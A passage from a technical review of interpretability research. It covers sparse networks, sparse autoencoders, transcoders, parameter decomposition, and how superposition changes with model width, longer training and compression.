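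The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists both problems.

Making a network sparse may also reduce its accuracy more when it has more to learn. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), models with 75% of their weights at zero did well on a narrow family of tasks but were less accurate after training on a broader one. Sparse models may have too few connections for the broader family, though a broader family can be harder for dense models too.

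### Do the models really use these small circuits?

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only some did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also sometimes misrepresented how the full model worked.

In one task, a sentence mentions two people, and the model has to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first. Every sentence used to search for circuits had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by choosing the pronoun that matched the first name or by choosing the one that didn't match the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it must have been using the first name. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that did well on the original sentences,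 but many of these circuits almost always failed when the genders matched.

Drori's method even found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The circuit had about 30 nodes and was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to have learned the task. The real task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes. A search that can switch off any combination of nodes can apparently create new circuits as well as find existing ones.

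Drori blames the search, not sparse training. The criticism also applies less directly to the OpenAI circuits, because Drori set disabled nodes to zero, while OpenAI set them to their average. Using averages may give more faithful circuits, but those circuits needed about 100 nodes even to choose between "he" and "she". Gao and colleagues also showed that disabling a circuit's nodes in the full model badly damages its performance on the task, so their circuits contain nodes the model needs. The sixteenfold difference is still better evidence that sparse models *can* do these tasks with small circuits than that they normally do.

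Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the problem by testing single weights on ordinary text. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "after a verb of speech". To pass, a rule had to apply to at most half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to work reliably on new text.

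In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The fairest comparison is between 9.6% and 1.5%, because those two models have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed. Sparse training evidently makes single weights much easier to explain, but most still have no short explanation by this test. Some weights may have failed because their effects are too small to measure reliably.

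### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Limiting how many neurons are active at once has smaller drawbacks than limiting connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on children's stories and let only a few neurons in each layer respond to each token. To score a neuron, they had a language model describe the text that activated it and then use the description to guess whether new text would activate it too. Random guessing scores 0.5.

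| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Having eight times as many neurons made them only slightly easier to describe. The limit on activity made a much larger difference. Dorrell and colleagues' theory predicts this, because in it neurons separate when they are plentiful and their activity is penalized. The result also agrees with Newgas's finding that networks with spare neurons may still spread each function over many of them.

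Reaching the same loss here took eight times as many neurons. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues estimate that a layer needs to be only about 2.3 times as wide to compensate for cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8. Their models have five layers and were trained on very simple text, so the ratio may not hold for larger ones.

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) tried a related method on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Before each block of neurons, the model has to express its activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large fixed set. They estimate that the largest models took 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as dense models of similar ability. That is a large increase, but far smaller than the one weight sparsity requires.

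Removing some connections barely affects performance. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that removes most attention connections from models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models kept only about 0.4% of these connections but predicted text as well as before, and circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections between components. As with the evolved networks that improved when Qin and colleagues deleted their cross-links, many of the original connections evidently weren't needed, and ordinary training had left them in place because nothing penalized them.

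### Does the price show that the best networks are not modular?

For the same compute on current hardware, a dense network clearly beats one with very few connections per neuron, but much of the gap comes from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies dense matrices and about 60 trillion for everything else, according to Gao and colleagues. A network whose nonzero weights are scattered can't make good use of the faster circuits. Gao and colleagues think even a chip designed for sparse networks couldn't fully close the gap, because the wiring needed to bring any weight to any input takes up space.

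The earlier example of a million ANDs shows how large this effect can be. The design with separate neurons has 2 million nonzero weights, slightly fewer than the 2.3 million the shared one might need. But if the ANDs cover every pair of about 1,415 inputs, the separate design's weights sit in a matrix with 1.4 billion entries, and standard hardware multiplies by every entry, including the zeros. The separate design would then take about 600 times as many multiplications as the shared one. With 10,000 inputs, the ratio would be about 3,300. Separate neurons could therefore require 100 to 1,000 times as much compute even if they used connections just as efficiently as shared ones.

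Imperfect training also accounts for some of the penalty. Many neurons in the OpenAI models never became active, and Gao and colleagues expect that better methods could choose more efficiently which weights to keep. They measured the penalty by comparing the best networks they could train, which may be far from the best possible.

A sparse network also need not be modular, because every part can still connect to every other part through a few steps, and circuits for different tasks can share nodes. Blocks like those of Golechha and colleagues would need less compute to run, since a layer split into four equal blocks needs only a quarter of the multiplications. Developers already use something similar in mixture-of-experts models, which divide layers into blocks called experts and use only a few for each token. This saves compute, but Korznikov and colleagues note that the experts remain polysemantic.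 A fixed compute budget can evidently favour large blocks even when functions inside each block still share neurons.

The evidence thus supports a narrower claim, that dense connections and shared neurons help when compute is limited and zeros take as much compute as other weights. To find out whether modular networks are worse in general, researchers would have to give dense networks and networks with separate blocks the same compute, then compare their performance and how many different functions depend on each neuron. They would also have to repeat the comparison with equal numbers of nonzero weights, since the two constraints could favour different designs.

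## Recovering separate features and mechanisms from shared components

Counting how many functions depend on each neuron can overstate how hard a network is to interpret. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, each neuron served several functions, yet a short description reproduced most of the network's behavior. This is the main argument against the view that sharing components makes networks impossible to understand. Functions that share neurons may still be separate in some other description of the network.

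In the lamp example, the shared design encodes eight lamps in three neurons. A researcher could add a unit that takes the first neuron's output, subtracts the second, adds the third, subtracts 1, and sets any negative result to zero. This unit outputs 1 for lamp 5, whose code is 101, and 0 for every other lamp. Similar units can pick out the other seven lamps. The researcher can then describe the network's state, without changing the network, using eight units that each represent one lamp.

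The researcher in this example already knew the code. In a real network, the units have to come from the network's activations or weights.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. It takes in the activations at one place, a list **x** of *n* numbers. An encoder turns them into a longer list **z** of *m* numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder uses **z** to reconstruct the original activations:

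$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{dec}z+b_{dec}$$

Each column of *W_dec* is a direction that may correspond to a feature, and the matching number in **z** is the strength of that feature in the current input. According to Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, *m* is typically 16, 32 or 64 times *n*. Training minimizes

$$L=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\bigr]$$

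The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the units' activations, and it keeps most units at zero. The columns of *W_dec* need a fixed length, or training could reduce the penalty by making the columns longer and the activations smaller.

Three units that copy the three neurons can reconstruct every lamp pattern. But lamp 7 turns on all three neurons, so it incurs a penalty of 3λ. If lamp 7 has its own unit, with a column of length 1, the penalty is only √3λ, or about 1.7λ. The penalty therefore favors representing lamps instead of neurons when there are enough units, but an autoencoder with only three units has too few to do this.

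The penalty also makes every feature come out too weak. If a feature has strength *a* and its unit has activation *z*, the loss is (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is lowest at *z* = *a* − λ/2. Features weaker than λ/2 disappear. TopK autoencoders avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the most active units instead of penalizing activity.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes two further distortions. In splitting, several narrow units replace a broad one, which happens more as the autoencoder gets wider. In absorption, a narrow unit activates in place of a broader one on some of the inputs the broader one should cover. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" as perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. When the text is about a dog, using separate units incurs a penalty of 2λ, but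 a single unit that points along the sum of the two directions incurs only √2λ. The "dog" unit therefore comes to represent both, and the "animal" unit stays off for dogs. Anyone who relied on the "animal" unit would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't treat dogs as animals.

### How much autoencoders recover

To test whether autoencoders find the right features, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. The features were random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. One type, TopK, recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

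When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the features were separable. The other three methods recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance, so good reconstruction didn't mean that a method had found the features.

Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues instead tested autoencoders on language models by comparing ordinary ones with versions in which some weights had to stay at or near their random starting values. The restricted versions scored about as well as the ordinary ones on how easy the units were to describe (0.87 against 0.90), how well single units matched known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and how precisely researchers could use units to edit the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

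High scores are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. But one of the restricted versions could still learn a lot, because its directions could turn until their cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8. This lets a direction that starts perpendicular to a feature reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, compared with a typical cosine of about 0.02 between two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions.

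Autoencoders have also done poorly against simpler methods. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski's *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoders did not beat logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, on 113 classification tasks. In another test, which tried to make a model answer in a chosen language, adding a direction computed directly from the activations scored 84.5, while a similar method based on an autoencoder scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. In both tests, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. An autoencoder can also suggest features nobody had thought to look for, which a classifier trained on a known concept can't do.

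### Transcoders and circuit graphs

An autoencoder describes what a network represents at one point, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder takes in the *input* to a block of neurons and predicts the block's *output*. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives the loss as

$$L=\lVert\hat{x}-\mathrm{MLP}(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

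where MLP(**x**) is the block's output. The transcoder can then replace the block with a wider one in which few units are active. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used such replacements to trace how one feature affects another. This extra ability need not make the reconstruction worse. In six comparisons on an image generator, *DifFRACT* (2026) found that transcoders did as well as autoencoders or slightly better at the same level of sparsity.

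Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, at Anthropic, built a cross-layer transcoder, whose units can contribute to the output of their own block and every later one. The predicted output of block ℓ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where *a* is the list of unit activations in each earlier block. They trained versions with up to 10 million units for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

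To explain the model's response to one prompt, they draw a graph of the active units. They hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine the positions each attention head reads from, and the factors that rescale the activations. They add an error node wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the block's true output. The input to each unit is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Node *s* contributes *a_s* *w*, its activation times the total weight of the paths from *s* to the unit. Finally, they remove the nodes and connections with the least influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%.

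One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". In the graph, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to units for writing each word's first letter, and then to units that promote "DAG". But even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

The error nodes make the graph match the original model exactly on the prompt it was built for, whether or not the transcoder has captured the computation. Without them, and with attention running normally, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so these prompts were fairly hard. Replacing many layers at once also lets errors build up. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision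 Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that replacing an image-recognition model's late layers barely affected performance, but replacing all its layers had a larger effect.

Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by changing a unit's activation in the original model, and the effects mostly agreed with the graphs. The graphs don't explain why an attention head attends to particular positions. A cross-layer transcoder can also leave out steps. If a network computes B from A and then C from B, a single unit for A can supply both B and C, and the sparsity penalty favours one active unit over two. The graph would then show A leading directly to C.

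### Features that are already neurons

Transcoders help separate features only if the neurons don't already do so. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 transcoders for models from three families. In late layers, about half of the transcoders' unit activations came from units that closely matched a single neuron, both in the direction they responded to and in the direction they added to the output.

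These units were also the most reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski twice trained a transcoder with about 32,000 units, 9,800 of the units had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those corresponded to single neurons. With a million units, only 22,000, or about 2%, had a match. A set of units that mostly changes from one training run to the next is unlikely to be the one correct list of the network's features.

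Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each block and added a simple linear correction. This preserved the original model's predictions better than replacing the blocks with transcoders did, although it reproduced the blocks' outputs less accurately. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder units at their strongest activations, but they mixed several meanings at weaker ones.

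Transcoder units were clearly better than neurons at detecting narrow features. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the transcoder unit and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated them most. The transcoder unit responded to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never did. Common functions in late layers may therefore need less work to separate than researchers had assumed, but rare ones do share neurons, as superposition predicts.

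### Separate features with tangled connections

Even a perfect list of features would not make the connections between them simple. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights. Using a transcoder, they rewrote it as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. These connections can't all vary independently, because they come from only 2.9 million weights and pass through the same 256 dimensions.

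Some of these connections are side effects of sharing. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The connection makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect, but other connections usually outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues could remove the 70% of connections with the least effect while raising the loss by only about 0.01. But in a random sample, nearly half of the connections improved predictions on average, so a full account would still include tens of millions of connections. They estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take about 2.4% of the connections, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of weights in the original model. They suspect that better-chosen features would need far fewer connections.

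### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition, which divides up a network's weights, was introduced by Braun and colleagues in the paper that described the compressed computation network. Their method looks for components that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with only a few needed to determine the output for any input. Apollo Research reports that the method largely separated the mechanisms in toy networks, but needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some of them. Each component was also as large as the whole network, so the method used too much memory for bigger models.

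Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, used much smaller pieces. They write each weight matrix as

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, *v_c*, and adds one direction to the output, *u_c*. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A small extra network estimates how important each piece is for the current input, as a number *g_c* from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between *g_c* and 1 and penalizes any change in the network's output. It also penalizes high importance, so a piece counts as important only if weakening it would change the output.

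Without the random numbers, the method could create a separate set of weights for each training input and mark only that set as important. This would reproduce every answer without revealing anything about the network. Random weakening prevents this because it would leave the sets for other inputs partly switched on, which would ruin the output.

In a toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, the method could use 20 pieces but used only five, one for each feature. It also split the input weights of the compressed computation network into 100 pieces, one for each function, although the functions share 50 neurons. This is some of the best evidence that mechanisms can remain separable when they share neurons. Later work disputed whether the network computes in superposition, but the evidence holds either way.

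The network's output weights behaved as one large part that was needed for every input. Braun and colleagues' earlier method had divided them into 100 components, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to a badly chosen setting. Their own method also wrongly split the weights when they made the importance penalty too strong. It would be hard to tell which decomposition to believe without a known right answer.

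### Parameter decomposition on a language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the method to small transformers, including part of GPT-2 small. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a stricter version to a whole four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They weaken pieces at random, but also search for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose weakening does the most damage, and train the decomposition to withstand it.

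The decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 matter for any one token. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, counted with a slightly stricter threshold. The number of transcoder units in use grew almost in proportion to the number available, so the decomposition apparently avoids the feature splitting that occurs in transcoders.

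The pieces also span components defined by the architecture, such as attention heads. In one layer, one head attends mainly to the previous token, and several others also attend to it substantially. A single pair of pieces, spread over those heads, accounts for most of this behaviour.

The table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model's predictions. The last column gives the share of the original training compute at which the model itself reached the same loss.

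| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unimportant pieces removed | 2.94 | 12% |

The pieces marked as important therefore miss much of what the model learned late in training. The decomposition also fails under a long search for harmful combinations. The divergence between its predictions and the original model's was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 25 after 160 steps, so some of the pieces marked as unimportant clearly matter in combination.

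This affects the size of circuits. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed everything else, 14 pieces were enough to close an angle bracket, but they failed completely under the adversarial search. A circuit trained to withstand the search had 162 pieces for a very similar prediction. As in Drori's experiments on sparse models, a small circuit can give the right answer without being the whole mechanism.

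The practical gains are modest so far. The method needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same loss when each used its usual training objective, but not when both used the same objectives. The researchers also edited one part by hand, which made the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects. In a post narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), they nevertheless call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale".

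### Kinds of sharing that would defeat these methods

All these methods assume that a network uses only a few of its features or mechanisms at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues write that if a network used everything on every input, it would not be modular and nobody could split it into functional units. In the compressed computation network, for example, the same output weights matter for every input, so a sparsity penalty does not favor any particular way of dividing them. Functions that are always active together could therefore stay mixed even if a person would call them different.

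Autoencoders and transcoders also assume that features are directions that roughly add together. The earlier example of three neurons that store *a*, *b* and their product *ab* breaks this assumption. The product isn't a weighted sum of *a* and *b*, so directions for *a* and *b* alone can't reconstruct all three neurons. An autoencoder can reconstruct them with four units, one for each combination of values, but those units represent four states instead of the two variables. For ten variables stored with all their products, it could need 1,024 units. Some features may also lie along curves or occupy several dimensions, and Lamsiyah and colleagues describe newer autoencoders for these shapes.

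Parameter decomposition makes weaker assumptions about features, but it can merge mechanisms that share a direction. If two mechanisms respond to different directions and add the same direction *u* to the output, then

$$u v_1^{\top}+u v_2^{\top}=u(v_1+v_2)^{\top}$$

The sum is a single valid piece, and a penalty on the number of important pieces doesn't favor splitting it. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network in which eight mechanisms merge in this way. They therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens for which a piece matters. A piece needed for 1,000 tokens has a penalty of 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,970, while two pieces needed for 500 tokens each have a combined penalty of about 8,970. Even so, some pieces in the language model seemed to have two unrelated functions, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs.

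The methods also need interference to be small. Suppose 1,000 unused mechanisms each shift an output by 0.001, half of them up and half down. Removing a random half typically changes the output by about 0.016, but removing all those that push it up changes it by 0.5. Whether these mechanisms count as unimportant depends on which removals the description must stay accurate after. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest including only changes that people might realistically make. If many functions share each neuron, a description that includes every small disturbance could be too long to be useful, while a shorter one would be wrong in rare cases.

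## What larger and more heavily trained models should look like inside

Methods for separating features that share space in a model work best when those features barely interfere with each other. A larger model has more room for features but also learns more of them. Longer training can add features without adding room.

### How interference falls with width

A model's width is the number of dimensions in its activations. In 2025 a group at MIT measured how width affects the errors of Elhage and colleagues' toy model, which compresses a long list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs it. The group used weight decay to control superposition. Under ordinary weight decay, the model represented about as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rest. Under negative weight decay, which makes the weights grow, it represented every feature, with overlapping directions.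 Weight decay thus reduced superposition by making the model represent fewer features.

With little superposition, most of the error came from the dropped features, so the benefit of extra width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the error fell roughly as 1/*m*, where *m* is the width, so doubling the width roughly halved the error. Fits to 1/*m*^α for three distributions of feature frequency gave α values of 1.01 ± 0.05, 1.0 ± 0.1 and 0.89 ± 0.05. The exponent rose well above 1 only when a few features were far more common than the rest.

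The reason is that two random directions in *m* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*m*, so the squared error that one feature causes in another is proportional to 1/*m*. Choosing the directions carefully instead of randomly barely reduces this error when features greatly outnumber dimensions. For 10,000 features in 100 dimensions, the lowest possible average squared overlap is 0.0099, compared with 0.01 for random directions.

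The group then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5) with up to 72 billion parameters. It treated each token in a model's vocabulary as a feature, and the token's row in the final matrix, which turns activations into predictions, as that feature's direction. Every token had a direction of substantial length, although tokens greatly outnumber dimensions (about 50,000 to 768 in the smallest GPT-2). The average squared overlap between directions fell roughly as 1/*m*, where *m* is the model's width, with a lot of scatter. The part of the loss that depends on width fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width cut it by almost half. A published scaling law for another family, Chinchilla, implies an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

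These exponents fit the theory, but also other explanations. If a wider model averages over more neurons that do the same job with independent errors, its squared error also falls as 1/*m*. The final matrix is also an unusually easy place to find superposition, because a model has to be able to produce every token, so finding it there reveals little about features in the middle of a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and adds that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even without superposition.

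If the theory does hold inside the network, a larger model can have as many features per dimension as a smaller one and still have less interference. Suppose one model has 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and another has 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions. Both have ten features per dimension, so we have no reason to expect cleaner neurons in the larger one. But the typical overlap between two directions falls from 0.03 to just under 0.01. If 50 other features are active with strength 1, their combined interference is typically about 0.21 in the smaller model and 0.07 in the larger one. A researcher who knows a feature's direction can therefore read it more accurately in the larger model, but has ten times as many features to find. The gain in accuracy disappears if the larger model also has ten times as many features active at once, because the interference is then 0.21 again.

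### When a model has room for every feature

In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) worked out how wide the toy model has to be to represent every feature. They used 10,000 equally common and equally important features, with an average of 50 active at once. In narrow models, the features split into a group with clear directions and a group with almost none, although nothing distinguished them beforehand. Wider models represented more features, until at a critical width every feature had a direction.

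Even the narrowest models represented more features than they had dimensions. The number of features per dimension was highest around the critical width. For a fixed list of features, widening a model therefore makes it more crowded at first, because it represents features that narrower models dropped. It becomes less crowded only once it represents every feature on the list.

With *n* features, of which *E* are active at once on average, the critical width grows as

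$$m^*\sim E\log\frac{n}{E}$$

For 10,000 features with 50 active, the right-hand side is about 265, and the critical width is some constant multiple of that. Doubling the total number of features raises it by only 13%, to about 300. Doubling the number active at once raises it by 74%, to about 460. A model should therefore need little extra width for richer data that only adds rare features, but a lot more for inputs that activate more features at once. Above the critical width, the error is also sensitive to the number of active features, growing roughly with its square.

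When some features were more common than others, the common ones took up more space and the critical width rose. Features in natural language vary greatly in frequency, so even large language models may lack room for their rarest features.

### Extra width goes to rarer functions

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied which functions a model learns as its width increases. In their theory, a model has to learn several tasks, each of which depends on several features. A feature's utility is its task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task. They prove that the best model of width *N* keeps the *N* features with the highest utility.

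Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%, and the features of each contribute 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of the common task have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the first feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.05. A model of width four learns only the common task. It needs a width of five to learn anything about the rare one, even though a width of two could hold the main feature of each.

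Longer training didn't solve this problem. Huang and colleagues trained small networks on 32 such tasks for 100,000 steps, and training up to ten times longer brought no further improvement. A narrow network learned something each time it saw the rare task, but updates for common tasks erased what it had learned before the rare task came up again. A wide network had already learned the common tasks so well that their updates were weak, so the rare task's features could build up.

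To test this on language models, they trained versions of OLMo, an open model, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They added two invented tasks to the training text, comparison and modular addition on 100 arbitrary tokens, at frequencies from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies and solved examples they hadn't seen. When the same number of comparison examples came in larger, less frequent groups, the models learned the task less well, as the theory predicts.

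Huang and colleagues also looked for interference between functions. For the first-layer neurons most involved in the comparison task, they measured the cosine between two directions of change in the weights, one that would improve the task and one that came from ordinary text. The cosine was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and about 0.0001 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Learning from ordinary text therefore disturbed the task less in the larger model, as expected if its functions overlapped less.

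This doesn't show that the task has its own neurons in the larger model. Each neuron in a wider model has more weights, and unrelated directions are closer to perpendicular in a larger space, so the result may come from the same geometric effect that weakens interference between features. The theory can't settle this, because its networks are linear and either keep a feature or drop it, with no superposition. It does explain why a larger model need not have much spare room. The extra width goes to functions that the smaller model left out.

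### Training a model of fixed size for longer

A partly trained model has slack, such as unused neurons and duplicate mechanisms. Further training gives it more chances to learn rare functions, and if its size is fixed, those functions eventually have to use neurons that already do something else. Component sharing should therefore rise until the slack is gone, then level off, because the model can then add a new function only by displacing an old one.

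The evidence for this is thin. Gao and colleagues found that longer training improved their sparse models but usually made the circuits larger. However, Bereska and colleagues found that a small network used fewer features once it stopped memorizing its training examples and began to generalize. Finding a general rule can free up room, so sharing need not rise steadily.

Chance also affects whether a network handles different tasks in separate parts. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) describes small networks that were trained on several artificial subtasks, then pruned as far as possible while keeping one group of subtasks intact. In some networks, pruning also wiped out the other subtasks, which must have relied on different parts. In others it didn't, and the outcome depended on the network's width and random starting weights. Comparing one short training run with one long one could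 therefore be misleading.

No one seems to have published a count of how many unrelated functions depend on each neuron at different points in a language model's training. The Pythia models would suit such a test, because their developers released copies saved throughout training. Huang and colleagues didn't test models trained on far more data than is usual for their size, in which unrelated functions should share neurons the most.

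### Distilled, pruned and rounded models

Developers often compress a trained model to make it cheaper to run. Compression could directly test how scarcity affects a model's structure, but most studies check whether an existing explanation of the model still holds afterward, not whether the remaining parts take on more functions.

Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) compares GPT-2 with its student DistilGPT-2, and also covers BERT and Llama models. The students compressed some parts of the teachers' circuits, rearranged others and left some out. They often depended more heavily on a few critical components, so disabling a component did more damage. That could mean each component had more functions, but it could equally mean the students had lost their backup copies. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) traces two circuits from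 GPT-2 into DistilGPT-2, which has half as many layers. One reappeared in a different arrangement, but the other, which picks out the right name in a sentence, collapsed entirely. When capacity is tight, a network may lose a function before it starts sharing parts between functions, as the compressed computation network did under squared error. DistilGPT-2 is as wide as GPT-2, though, so this tests a shortage of layers more than a shortage of neurons.

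Pruning sets some of a trained model's weights to zero. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on three language models before and after pruning and counted how many features matched. Rare features survived much more often than common ones. After the Wanda method pruned 30% of a Llama model's weights, 96% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 57% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features depend on heavily shared weights, which would make pruning more likely to damage them.

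A simpler explanation is possible. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting values shared at most 4% of their features. The match between original and pruned models was far higher, but those autoencoders apparently started from the same values. A unit that rarely activates gets few updates, so it may stay close to its starting direction in both autoencoders and match regardless of how pruning changed the model. The autoencoders' errors are also mixed evidence on crowding, since pruning made Gemma 3 models easier to reconstruct and Llama models harder.

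*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) avoided the matching problem by using existing autoencoders, without retraining, on pruned models. The autoencoders lost more of their usefulness when pruning changed the activations more. Removing a weight changes a neuron's input by the weight times the signal it carries, so a weight of 0.1 on a signal of 10 matters more than a weight of 0.5 on a signal of 1. Methods that take the signals into account, such as Wanda, preserved the autoencoders' usefulness much better than removing the smallest weights did. Middle layers were the most sensitive.

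These studies pruned finished models, which had no chance to reorganize. Training under a limit on connections, however, produced much smaller circuits in Gao and colleagues' models, and further training that removed attention connections also shrank circuits.

Quantization keeps every weight but rounds it to fewer bits. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) used one fixed autoencoder per model and counted a feature as surviving if its activations before and after rounding correlated above 0.9. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

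| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: features surviving | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: features surviving | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 98% | +1% | 99% | +3% |
| 7 | 86% | +2% | 81% | −6% |
| 6 | 62% | +15% | 51% | +4% |
| 5 | 38% | +71% | 28% | +18% |
| 4 | 15% | +371% | 12% | +46% |

At seven bits, Gemma predicted text slightly better than the original model, although nearly a fifth of its features had changed noticeably. An explanation of the original model may therefore no longer apply, even when predictions remain good. Down to six bits, most of the affected features became blurred but didn't disappear. In Gemma, only 5% of the features with the lowest peak activations survived at six bits, compared with 92% of those with the highest. Rare features were no more fragile than common ones once Duan accounted for how strongly they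 activated.

*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) looks at neurons instead. Quantization barely changed how many neurons never activate, and its effect on duplicate neurons varied from model to model. None of these compression studies measures how many unrelated functions each neuron serves. Models *trained* with very few bits per weight would be a better test, but nobody seems to have measured this in them either. Adler and Shavit's counting argument implies that such models need more weights to compute the same functions, so with a fixed number of weights, they should compute fewer functions.

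### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its experts for each token, so it can have many neurons while limiting how many are active. This combination should reduce sharing, judging by Korznikov and colleagues' small models, in which limiting activity helped much more than width alone.

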